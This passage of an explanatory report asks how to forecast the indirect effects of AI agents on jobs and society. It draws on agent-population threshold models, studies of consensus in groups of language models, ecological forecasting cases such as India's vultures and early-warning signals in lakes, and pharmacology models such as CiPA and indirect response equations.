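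In the paper's illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, half the rate the group needs to grow. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4% relative to its previous value. The tested group would shrink, but a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

The laboratory could try to find the threshold by measuring how success improves across small groups, but the estimate would be very uncertain. With the same formula, the threshold is about 1,800 agents if each doubling of group size cuts failures by 1.7%, and about 220 if it cuts them by 3.1%. In the original illustration, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the success rate only from 7.8% to 10%, so the laboratory would need very many trials to measure the improvement precisely.

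The threshold also depends on Crawley and Tanaka's stated assumptions that the share of agents lost is the same at every group size, that nothing the agents need runs short, and that extra agents keep adding useful work. In an appendix, they relax the last assumption. If a bottleneck limits the group's useful work, the threshold moves to about 550 agents, or disappears if agents gain too little from working together. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents and shrinks outside that range.

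Nobody has tested whether such a threshold exists. Crawley and Tanaka find that their formula fits reasonably well with results OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks. They treat this only as a consistency check, because many curves would fit three points and neither benchmark measures population growth. They also note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published multi-agent results on security tasks cover at most 16. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measure how ability changes with group size, and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

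Animal populations give some support to the general idea. *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family* lists species reported to die out below a threshold density, including the quokka, the woodland caribou and the gypsy moth. But *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* calls Allee effects "exceedingly poorly documented", mainly because animals in sparse populations are hard to find. Developers can collect such evidence more easily because they can set the size of a test group.

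Simulations with language models provide more direct evidence that group size matters, though they concern opinions and conventions, not population growth. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had groups of models play a simple coordination game. Earlier work had found collective biases in this setting that no single model showed. The effect of group size was nonlinear and differed from model to model.

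*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines work by De Marzo, Castellano and García, who showed each model the opinions of its peers. If *m* is the lead of one opinion over the other, from −1 to 1, a model adopts the first opinion with probability ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1], where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The expected lead in the next round is tanh(β*m*), which is about β*m* when the lead is small. A small lead therefore grows into a consensus if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1.

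They found that β falls as the group gets larger. For Llama-3-70B, an older model from Meta, β reached 1 at about 50 agents, while more capable models could still agree in groups of about 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to perception, because models have trouble detecting a slight majority in a long list of opinions. A trial with 20 copies of Llama would have shown a consensus that 200 copies could not reach, so small trials can lead researchers to overestimate collective behaviour as well as underestimate it.

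### What would count as a population of commercial agents

Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as one member of a population if it is active and can help add other members. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one member if they act as a single system. This definition suits agents that spread by themselves, but commercial agents increase in number mainly because people and companies start more of them. For commercial agents, the equivalent of a birth rate is therefore the adoption rate, which depends on price, usefulness and what competitors do.

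What to count also depends on the effect under study. Published figures mostly count users, and one user may run several agents at once. An employer is affected by the number of applications that arrive, regardless of how many agents sent them. Developers can count active agents from their own logs. Companies that deal with agents can count them when the agents identify themselves, as Uber did with its ride bookings. Counting is easiest on a closed platform. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites studies of about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network populated by language-model agents.

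A death rate is harder to define. Many agents stop when their task is finished, so a literal death rate would be very high and a poor guide to whether agents were becoming more common. A better equivalent is the share of people or firms that stop using agents in a given month. Developers could calculate this share from account records, and outside researchers could estimate it by surveying the same users repeatedly. Contrary to the model's assumption, it probably won't be constant, because a price rise or a security scandal could lead many firms to cancel at once.

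The most obvious resource is computing power. Its price is easy to observe, but its supply responds to demand, because companies build more data centres when more people want agents. An animal's food supply usually doesn't respond this way. For example, grass doesn't grow faster when there are more hares.

Agents also use up the attention of the people who receive their work, but the ecological analogy is weakest here. Hares that overgraze a field go hungry, and their numbers fall. An agent that exhausts recruiters' attention can keep running, and its user pays almost nothing to send another hundred applications. Agent use falls only if users give up after getting no replies, or if employers impose a fee or a limit. Employers could measure recruiters' attention from their own records, as the hours spent screening applications for each vacancy.

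## What ecologists' experiments and field records show

Loop analysis takes the network as given. Ecologists studying a real community usually have to infer the network from counts of animals, and some have tested how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

### Forecasting the contents of a jar

The most discouraging test used some of the simplest communities ecologists study. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) used data on 110 laboratory communities of three to five species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that live in water. Another team had kept the communities in constant conditions for 19 days and used video to estimate the numbers of every species daily. Managers of forests and fisheries almost never have records this complete.

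Botelho and colleagues fitted the standard model for such work, the generalised Lotka–Volterra model. It sets the growth rate per head of species *i* to

*r*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*n*ⱼ

where *r*ᵢ is the species' own growth rate, *n*ⱼ is the number of species *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the effect that each member of species *j* has on species *i*. The signs of the *a*ᵢⱼ make up the signed network. With five species, the fit has to settle 5 growth rates, 25 effects and 5 starting numbers. Many very different sets of these 35 values matched the counts about equally well, so the team kept 500 fitted models for each community instead of choosing a winner.

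They first fitted models to 18 days of data and used them to forecast day 19. Among the 50 best-fitting models for each community, many came within 25% of the true number for at least one species, but none did for every species. Assuming that day 19 would be the same as day 18 worked as well as the models, with a slightly lower median error.

The team then simulated steady pressure on one species and checked whether each species would be more or less numerous three days later than it would have been otherwise. They called the answer unambiguous if at least 85% of the 500 models gave the same one. The answer was ambiguous for 91% of the simulated interventions. The models also differed in how the species interacted. The team could clearly identify an interaction as competition, mutual benefit, or predation in fewer than 1% of cases, whereas Yodzis had known which species ate which.

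Castro, Vida and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting*. When a population rises, peaks and settles, its curve has at most about five independent features, such as the height of the peak and the level at which it settles. Counting the animals more often gives a more detailed curve but adds no new features. *N* species therefore supply about 5*N* pieces of information, while the model has *N* + *N*² parameters, not counting the starting numbers. These totals are equal at four species, but at ten the model has 110 parameters and the curves supply only about 50 pieces of information. Castro and colleagues also added noise to simulated data and found that models with some of the signs wrong could still reproduce the curves well, so a good fit did not show that the signs were right.

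An analyst who fitted a ten-part model of hiring to monthly counts of applications, vacancies and referrals would face the same shortage. Information from outside these counts, such as employers' accounts of why they dropped the cover letter, would reduce the shortage by ruling out some of the model's links.

### Whether uncertain models can still guide decisions

A manager deciding whether to remove a predator often doesn't need a full forecast and may only need to know whether a threatened species would end up better or worse off. Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, tested whether poorly constrained models can answer that question. They generated 1,000 virtual ecosystems of two to nine species, simulated 20 years of imperfect monitoring, fitted Lotka–Volterra models to the results, and predicted how eradicating a predator would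 affect other species after ten years. Even when the simulated counts were made only once every four years, with errors of about 40%, the models got the direction of the effect right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team gave the models a partly wrong network, accuracy fell but stayed above 65%.

These results are compatible with the ciliate study, because its 91% measures disagreement among models, and nobody put real pressure on the ciliates to see which models were right. If 65% of the models predict an increase, Botelho and colleagues call the answer ambiguous, while Adams and colleagues check whether the majority was correct. However, Adams and colleagues made their test easier by generating the data with the same equations they later fitted and by letting nothing except the eradication disturb the virtual ecosystems. A decisive experiment would fit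 models to undisturbed jars, then remove a species from a matching set to test their predictions.

Suppose a forecast has a 70% chance of predicting the right direction, and acting on it brings a benefit *b* if it is right and a loss *l* if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average if 0.7*b* is greater than 0.3*l*, so the loss must be less than about 2.3 times the benefit. That accuracy is good enough for a small trial that a manager can reverse, but not for an irreversible step. Accuracy also falls quickly when forecasts are chained together. If three successive links each have a 70% chance of the right sign, independently of one another, the whole chain has the right sign only 53% of the time. The figure stays above half because two wrong signs cancel out.

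The ciliate study appeared in *Ecology Letters* in 2025 and drew a reply in April. In *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Woodstock and Harris (2025) agree that such forecasting is difficult but object to the sweeping "cannot" in the ciliate study's title. They point out that the simple equations leave out well-known limits on predation. Predators get full, need time to handle each catch, and lose track of prey that hide. They add that fisheries managers already use more detailed models that have passed expert review, for example to set catch limits for forage fish off the US Atlantic coast and to account for the effects of toxic algal blooms on a grouper in the Gulf.

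In October, a clarification to *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* (2025) responded by narrowing the paper's claim to models of several interacting species. The researchers also said that a single study cannot show how common such failures are, but they stood by their findings. They had already tried a penalty for overfitting, a more nonlinear model and a different measure of fit, and none of these helped. They accept that the equations may have been wrong for these ciliates, but doubt that more complicated ones would solve the problem, since extra parameters are even harder to estimate.

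Woodstock and Harris are right that one model's failure in jars is not enough to discredit a whole discipline. But they report no error rates, and a model that has passed review and entered use may still forecast badly. Their best examples also come from fisheries, where managers have long records and can set a catch limit, see what happens and adjust. Nobody forecasting the effects of AI agents on a profession has yet been through many such rounds.

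In *The Forecast Trap* (2022), the ecologist Carl Boettiger uses classic examples from fisheries to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse catches or fewer fish. Managers still grow more confident in the model, because the data keep matching its forecasts. Boettiger recommends considering a broader set of models. His results support Adams and colleagues' view that forecast accuracy is different from usefulness, but they also mean that a model's usefulness has to be tested separately.

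### How much of the change is indirect

Rocky seashores have given ecologists some of their best evidence on indirect effects, because the animals are small and mostly stay put, and researchers can bolt cages over them. In *Predicting Direct and Indirect Effects*, Wootton (1994) used cages to keep birds off patches of shore. Goose barnacles increased, while mussels, acorn barnacles and whelks declined. Protection from predators cannot directly harm mussels, so their decline had to be indirect. Birds eat goose barnacles, which compete with mussels for space, so the birds had been helping the mussels. The experiment measured only the birds' total effect, so Wootton compared explanations using path analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among possible routes.

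Menge (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Marine Rocky Intertidal Interaction Webs*, pooled experiments from 23 rocky-shore habitats in which researchers removed or excluded species. Indirect effects accounted for about 40% of the resulting change, with a range of 24% to 61%. This share did not rise with the number of species. Of the 565 indirect effects he identified, 35% were keystone predation, in which a predator helps one species by eating its competitor, and 25% were apparent competition, in which two prey species harm each other by feeding a shared predator.

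Menge concluded that the frequency and importance of indirect effects may be more predictable than theory suggests. However, his survey tested no forecasts; he classified effects that experiments had already revealed, and he counted only chains of strong interactions. The survey does give forecasters a base rate. Indirect effects accounted for about two-fifths of the change on these shores, so someone who considered only direct effects could have known in advance roughly how much change they would miss, without knowing which species it would involve.

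Menge's follow-up, *Detection of direct versus indirect effects* (1997), found that indirect effects appeared at the same time as direct ones or shortly afterwards, although many ecologists had expected them to take much longer. On average, most effects of both kinds became statistically significant within the first 20% to 40% of an experiment. An experiment can't reveal effects that begin after it ends, so the finding is weak evidence about slow ones. It may also not carry over to professions, because barnacles and mussels respond to empty space within a season or two, while the makeup of a profession changes only as people enter and leave it.

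Results from open water are less encouraging. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, combined experimental data with simulations but could not determine whether fish raise or lower the numbers of most kinds of plankton. The effects were more predictable for broader groups of species and in longer experiments. A forecaster of AI's effects could similarly predict what happens to entry-level office jobs as a whole before trying to predict what happens to junior paralegals. But a broad group can remain stable even as some of its members disappear.

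### Surprises outside the laboratory

Some forecasts fail because the model leaves out an important process. In *Understanding and Predicting Ecological Dynamics*, Daniel Doak and colleagues (2008) define an ecological surprise as a large, unanticipated change in the numbers of a species that results from a process nobody had suspected. They surveyed established field ecologists and found that most had encountered at least one in their careers. More data on the links already in the model would not have prevented these surprises. The survey can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counted the expectations that came true, but it suggests that a forecast's stated margin of error is usually too narrow.

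Malgas and Marcus are islands about four kilometres apart off South Africa. Rock lobsters were abundant around Malgas Island and ate whelks, while Marcus Island had hardly any lobsters and huge numbers of whelks. In 1988, the ecologists Amos Barkai and Christopher McQuaid reported moving a thousand lobsters to Marcus Island, where food was plentiful. The whelks unexpectedly swarmed over the lobsters and ate them, and within a week the researchers could find none alive. The explanation, which came only after the lobsters had died, was that the direction of predation depended on how many of each species there were. A signed network drawn at Malgas Island would have had the link between lobsters and whelks backwards at Marcus Island.

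#### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

In 1978, managers on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, introduced a virus to control the rabbits that were stripping the island's vegetation. With fewer rabbits to eat, the island's feral cats killed more seabirds, so managers began removing the cats and had finished by 2001. Rabbit numbers then rose sharply. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues used rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images to trace the damage in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009). They estimated that the vegetation had changed across nearly 40% of the island and that further conservation work would cost more than 24 million Australian dollars.

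Cats were known to eat rabbits, and Bergstrom and colleagues describe the cascade as theoretically plausible. The managers had a plan that covered several pests, but they mistakenly relied on the virus alone to keep rabbit numbers down. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that a risk assessment must explicitly plan for the indirect effects of an intervention.

Even in hindsight, ecologists disagree about what caused the rabbit boom. John Dowding and colleagues replied in the same year that the cats' role had been overstated. Rabbits had been abundant in the 1970s, when cats were present, and the virus had since become less effective. If they are right, some of the boom would have happened with the cats still there. Nobody can cleanly separate the two causes, because there was no comparable island where the cats remained. The managers later targeted rabbits, rats and mice together, and in 2014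 declared the island free of all three.

#### India's vultures

The longest cascade that researchers have traced into human society began with the painkiller diclofenac. It had been used in human medicine for years when its patent expired and cheap generic versions reached Indian farmers in the early 1990s, who gave it to sick cattle. Many farmers left dead cattle in the open, where tens of millions of vultures ate them, and a vulture that ate a recently treated animal died of kidney failure. Within about 15 years, the most common vulture species had declined by more than 99%.

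Nobody foresaw that diclofenac would kill vultures. Ornithologists documented the birds' collapse in the late 1990s and at first suspected an infectious disease. In 2004, Lindsay Oaks and colleagues identified the drug as the cause by finding it in dead vultures in Pakistan and reproducing the kidney failure in captive ones. Another team calculated that lethal amounts of the drug in fewer than 1% of livestock carcasses were enough to cause the decline. Vultures feed in crowds and range widely, so one carcass can kill many birds. A survey of average exposure would probably have suggested little risk. India banned the veterinary use of the drug in 2006.

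The later effects were easier to predict once the vultures were disappearing. Carcasses would rot or feed stray dogs, and more dogs would mean more rabies. In 2008, Anil Markandya and colleagues estimated that the vultures' decline had led to almost 50,000 extra deaths from rabies between 1992 and 2006.

Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, measured the effect on deaths from all causes. They compared districts whose habitat had suited vultures with districts where few vultures had ever lived, before and after farmers began to use the drug. Death rates in the former vulture districts rose by more than 4% relative to the others, or about half a million additional deaths between 2000 and 2005. Sales of rabies vaccine also rose there and water quality worsened, as one would expect if carcasses were the cause. The estimate assumes that nothing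 else raised death rates in those districts at the same time.

The later estimate is about ten times the earlier one and covers a shorter period. The two count different things, but most of the gap probably comes from causes of death that the rabies calculation left out, such as diseases spread by dirty water. Researchers could have correctly identified one way the loss of vultures led to human deaths and still badly underestimated the total.

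Researchers first observed the vultures' decline, then found its cause by experiment, and only then could anyone work out what further effects might follow. By the time India banned the drug, most of the vultures were dead, and vultures breed too slowly to recover quickly. The full estimate of human deaths came 18 years after the ban. An early count of vultures would have been more useful than a better model of the food web, because no such model would have included a cattle painkiller.

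### Warning signs before abrupt change

Some ecologists try to detect that a system is close to an abrupt change without knowing its network. Their method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold.

For example, suppose an office can screen 100 applications a day and normally receives 50. If an extra 100 arrive at once, its spare capacity clears them in two days. If it normally receives 90 a day, clearing the same surge takes 10 days, and at 99 it takes 100 days. At 100 or more, the backlog never clears. An observer who saw recoveries slowing could tell that the office was nearing its limit, even without knowing its capacity.

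In the mathematical version, a small departure from the resting state shrinks at a rate *r*, so a fraction e⁻ʳ of it remains after one unit of time. The departure at each reading is therefore e⁻ʳ times the previous one, plus the effect of new random shocks. Because the new shocks are independent of the past, the correlation between successive readings is also e⁻ʳ. As recovery slows from *r* = 1 to *r* = 0.1, this correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, so each reading is more like the last. The readings also vary more, because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. If the shocks keep the same strength, the variance is proportional to 1/*r*, so it increases tenfold over the same range.

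#### Tests in whole lakes

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on an entire lake in the northern United States. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, and over three years the team gradually added largemouth bass, which eat them. They expected the bass to take control of the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The food web changed as expected, and the algae in the altered lake showed slower recovery and rising variance, among other signs, more than a year before the change was complete.

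In a 2017 study, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom, having decided beforehand the level of the warning signs at which they would stop. They stopped when the signs crossed that level, and the bloom soon subsided. A large bloom developed in a second lake that they kept fertilising.

The researchers made these predictions before the event and checked them against an undisturbed lake. But they already knew from earlier work that a threshold existed, what was pushing the lake towards that threshold, and which variable to watch. Someone who watches a labour market for signs of trouble knows none of this for certain, and there may be no undisturbed labour market for comparison.

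#### False alarms

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings found a flaw in much of the evidence from historical records. Researchers typically pick a system known to have collapsed and find warning signs in its record. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold and selected the few that happened to collapse by chance. The usual indicators gave false alarms unusually often in these populations. A population that collapses by chance must have had a run of losses, during which each reading resembles the one before. To learn how often the signs mislead, researchers also need records of systems that did not collapse.

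False alarms are a serious problem when abrupt changes are rare. Suppose an indicator detects 80% of approaching changes and gives a false alarm in 10% of stable systems. If researchers use it to monitor 100 professions, five of which are close to a threshold, it will flag four of those five and about nine or ten of the other 95, so about 70% of its alarms will be false.

Tests on social data have given mixed results. Sean Downey and colleagues (2016) examined population estimates for Neolithic Europe, reconstructed from radiocarbon dates, and found warning signs before populations collapsed. However, they chose societies known to have collapsed, so Boettiger and Hastings's criticism applies. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied three American and two European stock indices before major crashes of the past century. Variance rose, but successive readings did not become more alike.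 They concluded that large shocks had probably pushed the markets across a threshold while they were still far from it, rather than the markets approaching it gradually. Slowing recovery gives no warning of such a change. Rising variance might, but they caution that it can also give false alarms.

#### How long a record the method needs

Detecting a slowdown in recovery takes a minimum amount of data. Suppose recovery slows by half, from *r* = 1 to *r* = 0.5, which raises the correlation between successive readings from 0.37 to 0.61. An estimate of a correlation ρ from *n* readings has a standard error of about √((1 − ρ²)/*n*). For the rise to be twice its standard error, an analyst needs about 105 readings before the slowdown and another 105 after it. More frequent readings help only up to a point, because the analyst has to see the system disturbed and recovering many times. Even a continuous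 record has to cover about 48 recovery times in each period, where a recovery time is how long a departure took to shrink to 37% of its size before the slowdown.

The length of record needed therefore depends on how quickly the system recovers. If a job board's backlog recovers from a surge in about three days, the two periods total less than ten months, and the company could run the test on its own logs. If employers take a year to settle into new hiring habits after a disturbance, the two periods total 96 years. The method suits the early, fast effects in a cascade, such as overloaded screening, but is almost useless for the slow later ones.

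AI agents have not been widely used for long enough for any but the fastest of these records, and a long series from before agents arrived covers only the first of the two periods. The method also assumes that the pressure builds slowly compared with the system's recovery, as it did when Carpenter's team added bass over three years, but the use of AI agents has multiplied within months. An employer that reviews its hiring process once a year would have had no chance to recover between one reading and the next.

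## Theory from pharmacology: predicting side effects and delayed effects

Drug developers also lack a long record when a new compound goes on sale, so they estimate its later effects from the molecules it binds and from what they know of the body's responses. Systems pharmacology makes these estimates by combining a mathematical model of the body in health and disease with a model of how the drug moves through the body and acts on it, as *Systems immunology* describes.

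For a drug that relaxes the blood vessels, the first equations give the amount in the blood hour by hour, as the gut absorbs it and the liver and kidneys remove it. The next equations convert that amount into a drop in blood pressure, and the last ones add the body's compensation. *Kinetics of drug action in disease states* explains that this compensation can make a drug's effect fade with continued use (tolerance) or make the body overshoot when treatment stops (rebound). The invented grant fund would also show a rebound. If machine-written submissions suddenly ended, the extra screening would continue for a while, and honest applicants would briefly do better than they did when the screening was holding those submissions back.

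Companies sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than 80 submissions based on systems pharmacology in 2023, according to *A mechanistic quantitative systems pharmacology framework for glucosamine sulfate in knee osteoarthritis*. But the field is still young, and *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Models of Anti‐Amyloid Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* notes that these models lack formal regulatory guidance and that developers build most of them from scratch. *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers* points out that the available data are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters, a problem ecologists also had in their experiments with jars of ciliates.

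### Predicting what else a drug will bind

Many side effects are off-target effects, which occur when a drug acts on a molecule other than its intended target. *Large Scale Prediction and Testing of Drug Activity on Side-Effect Targets* (Lounkine, Keiser et al., 2012) tested whether a computer program could find such molecules for 656 approved drugs among 73 proteins that earlier research had linked to side effects. For each protein, the program measured how closely a drug's chemical structure resembled the whole set of compounds known to bind that protein. If the resemblance was much greater than expected by chance, the program predicted that the drug would bind the protein too.

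The program picked 1,644 of more than 47,000 pairs of drug and protein. The public database it used already listed 403 of these, so only 1,241 were real predictions. The team found 348 of them in commercial databases the program had not seen, and tested another 694 in the laboratory. The tests confirmed 151, disproved 478 and left 65 unclear. Of the 1,042 predictions the team checked, 48% were right and 46% were wrong.

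The laboratory tests are more useful for finding surprises, because they covered the drug-protein pairs missing from every database. Only 22% of those predictions held up, but a pair picked at random would have had roughly a one in ten chance, since the drugs acted on an average of seven of the 73 proteins.

The team then linked proteins to side effects by counting how often they occurred together. Their score is

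*ef* = *p* / (*AT*/*P*)

where *p* is the number of times a side effect and a protein occur together, *A* and *T* are the numbers of times each occurs with anything, and *P* is the total number of pairs. For upper abdominal pain and COX-1, an enzyme that aspirin blocks, chance would give 6,046 × 2,188 / 681,797, or about 19 joint occurrences. The data contained 45, so the score is 2.3. This helped to explain why chlorotrianisene, a synthetic oestrogen, gives people stomach pain. The program had predicted that it would block COX-1, although its intended target is a quite different protein. In blood from six volunteers, it stopped platelets from clumping about as well as a standard painkiller that blocks the enzyme.

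But binding a protein is only the first step toward a side effect. Chlorhexidine bound 34 of the 54 proteins researchers tested it on, but it has fewer side effects than one would expect because people use it on the skin and little reaches the blood. Tacrolimus binds few proteins but has many side effects because it suppresses the immune system, which is what doctors prescribe it for. The program also failed to predict that promazine binds a histamine receptor, though it would have succeeded with a later edition of the same database. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on how many binding experiments other people have already done.

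### Torcetrapib

A drug can do what its designers intended and still harm patients. Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, so cardiologists expected the drug to prevent them.

In the main trial, 15,067 high-risk patients received either a statin alone or a statin with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. But the death rate in this group was 58% higher than in the group taking a statin alone. The organisers stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

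Problems also appeared in smaller trials. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes one with 900 patients, in which the drug improved cholesterol but raised blood pressure by 2.8 mm Hg and had no measurable effect on the overall thickness of the artery walls. Researchers reproduced the rise in blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP for the drug to block, so it was an off-target effect.

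*Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to this and related off-target effects. *High-Density Lipoprotein* objects that these effects would have had to be implausibly harmful, cancelling the large benefit expected from better cholesterol and then raising deaths as well. It adds that dalcetrapib, a similar drug that did not raise blood pressure, also failed to reduce deaths from heart disease. The objection assumes that the expected benefit was real, which it may not have been. A third drug of the class, anacetrapib, did reduce heart attacks and similar events, and *Lipid management in type 2 diabetes and non-HDL-cholesterol* suggests that it did so by lowering harmful cholesterol. The developers most likely left out a link from the drug to blood pressure and overestimated the link from HDL to survival.

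A drug can cause harm without off-target effects. Rofecoxib, a painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes, and *Beyond Body Weight* reports that researchers generally attribute these to the drug's effect on its intended target, an enzyme that also helps prevent clots. The hiring example resembles rofecoxib more than torcetrapib, because employers who drop the cover letter are reacting to what the agents were built to do.

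Pharmacologists still struggle to predict patients' outcomes from intermediate measures. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November 2026 that pelacarsen had not significantly reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events in a trial of 8,323 patients. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a blood particle that genetic studies had long implicated in heart disease. Regulators nevertheless sometimes act on intermediate measures. The European Commission approved obicetrapib, a newer CETP blocker, in September 2026 but required its maker to supply the results of the trial on heart attacks and deaths later, according to *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (secwatch.observer, 2026). The hours that AI agents save and the tasks they complete are also intermediate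 measures.

The rat experiment suggests a test that could also be used for AI. Suppose a firm adopts agents and hires fewer juniors. The agents may be doing the juniors' work, or the firm may be cutting posts to pay for the agents. An analyst could look at departments whose work agents can't do. If junior hiring falls there as well, either the agents are affecting it in some way other than replacing juniors, or something else is causing the drop.

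### Computer models of heart-rhythm risk

After each beat, a heart cell resets itself electrically, largely by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. A drug that blocks this channel delays the reset and can, rarely, trigger a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. Guidelines from 2005 called for companies to test new drugs for hERG blocking and for a longer QT interval, the part of the heart trace that reflects the reset. These tests caught the dangerous drugs but also flagged many harmless ones. Some drugs that block hERG also block a sodium or calcium current that works in the opposite direction, and the two effects can cancel out. The result depends on which route is stronger, as it does for honest applicants at the invented fund.

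An international project called CiPA therefore put the strengths of these effects into a simulated human heart cell. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) describes how the simulation was tested. Specialists sorted 28 existing drugs into high, intermediate and low risk. Modellers tuned the simulated cell on 12 of them, then tested it without further changes on the other 16, using criteria for success agreed in advance.

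The model correctly ranked a low-risk drug against a riskier one 89% of the time with one set of laboratory measurements and 98% of the time with another. It met every target for acceptable performance. Its predictions were badly wrong for metoprolol with the first set, and for disopyramide and domperidone with the second. Because the two sets produced different errors, Li and colleagues suspect that the measurements caused some of them. They also suggest that other medicines taken alongside some of the drugs may have affected the true risk.

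This test is stricter than any the ecological forecasts have passed, but it included only 16 drugs. The published margins of error account for uncertainty in the measurements, but not for how the results might have differed if the specialists had chosen other drugs. Researchers also disagree about how much detail the model needs. *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric in Discerning Torsades De Pointes* argues for a much simpler measure, using the same 28 drugs, while Li and colleagues found that simple formulas did worse.

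Regulators have accepted such models in a limited role. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) lets companies submit a model's results as part of the evidence. The developer must disclose the whole algorithm, state which kinds of drug it covers, test it on drugs not used to tune it, and show how uncertain measurements affect the prediction. Derakhchan, Rockley and colleagues (2026) note in *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* that the CiPA methods are optional. They found no public figures on how often regulators accept the results, and no published case in which the results decided whether a drug was approved.

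Forecasters of AI's effects could adopt the FDA's rules now. Assembling an equivalent of the 28 drugs would be much harder, because it would require a couple of dozen earlier technologies that worked through the same links as agents do and whose effects on hiring are well established.

### The indirect response model

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, takes days to work fully. It stops the liver from making working clotting factors, but the ones already in the blood remain until the body clears them. To account for this delay, Levy proposed the indirect response model in 1969. Its basic form is

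d*R*/d*t* = *k*ᵢₙ(1 − *I*) − *k*ₒᵤₜ*R*

Here *R* is the amount of whatever the drug affects, *k*ᵢₙ is the rate at which the body makes it, and *k*ₒᵤₜ is the fraction it loses per unit of time. *I* is the share of production that the drug blocks. *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery* gives this version and three others, in which the drug speeds up production, slows loss or speeds up loss.

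The same equation can describe a profession. Suppose there are 100 experts, 5% leave each year and 5 people enter, so the total is steady. Then agents take over the tasks on which beginners used to train, and entry halves. With *k*ᵢₙ = 5, *k*ₒᵤₜ = 0.05 and *I* = 0.5, the number of experts after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = 50 + 50e^(−0.05*t*)

After two years there are 95.2 experts, so an observer might conclude that agents had hardly affected the profession. After twenty years there are 68.4, and the number is still falling toward 50. The size of the eventual fall depends on *I*, and its speed depends only on *k*ₒᵤₜ, the rate at which experts leave. The decline will therefore take longest to become noticeable in professions with long careers.

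Early figures also can't show whether the profession will compensate for a shortage of experts. If the shortage raises pay and so attracts an extra 0.05 entrants a year for each missing expert, the total settles at 75 instead of 50.

| Years after entry halves | Experts, no compensation | Experts, with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| **5** | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| **10** | 80.3 | 84.2 |
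| **20** | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| **Eventually** | 50 | 75 |

After two years the two columns differ by only about 0.2 experts in a hundred (before rounding). No survey would detect that difference, even though one profession will end up 50% larger than the other.

The number of entrants is a far better early indicator than the total because it drops by half immediately, when the total has barely moved. An analyst who wants early warning should therefore look for the rate that agents directly affect. Real hiring data make this possible in some occupations.

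The later fall is certain only if entry stays low. If the profession restored full entry after two years, it would never be more than about 5% short of experts. If it waited ten years, it would still be 12% short a decade after that, because new entrants replace the missing experts as slowly as they disappeared.

#### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the same share of experts leaves every year. In a profession where many people are close to retirement, the number would fall sooner. The example also ignores training time. If training takes six years and agents halve the number of people who start it, the number of experts stays at 100 for six years and is still about 75 after twenty. Pharmacologists model such delays by adding a chain of intermediate stages (transit compartments), which *Teaching computational systems biology with an eye on quantitative systems pharmacology*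 includes among the basic tools of the field. Finally, the equation treats a newcomer as equal to the veteran who leaves, so it would not show a loss of skill in a profession whose size stayed the same.

Agents might instead drive experts out. If 5 experts still enter each year but the share leaving each year doubles to 10%, the profession also shrinks to 50 experts, but twice as fast, with about 57 left after twenty years. A forecaster therefore needs to know both which rate agents change and by how much.

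The size of *I* depends on the dose. In the usual formula,

*I* = *I*ₘₐₓ*C* / (*IC*₅₀ + *C*)

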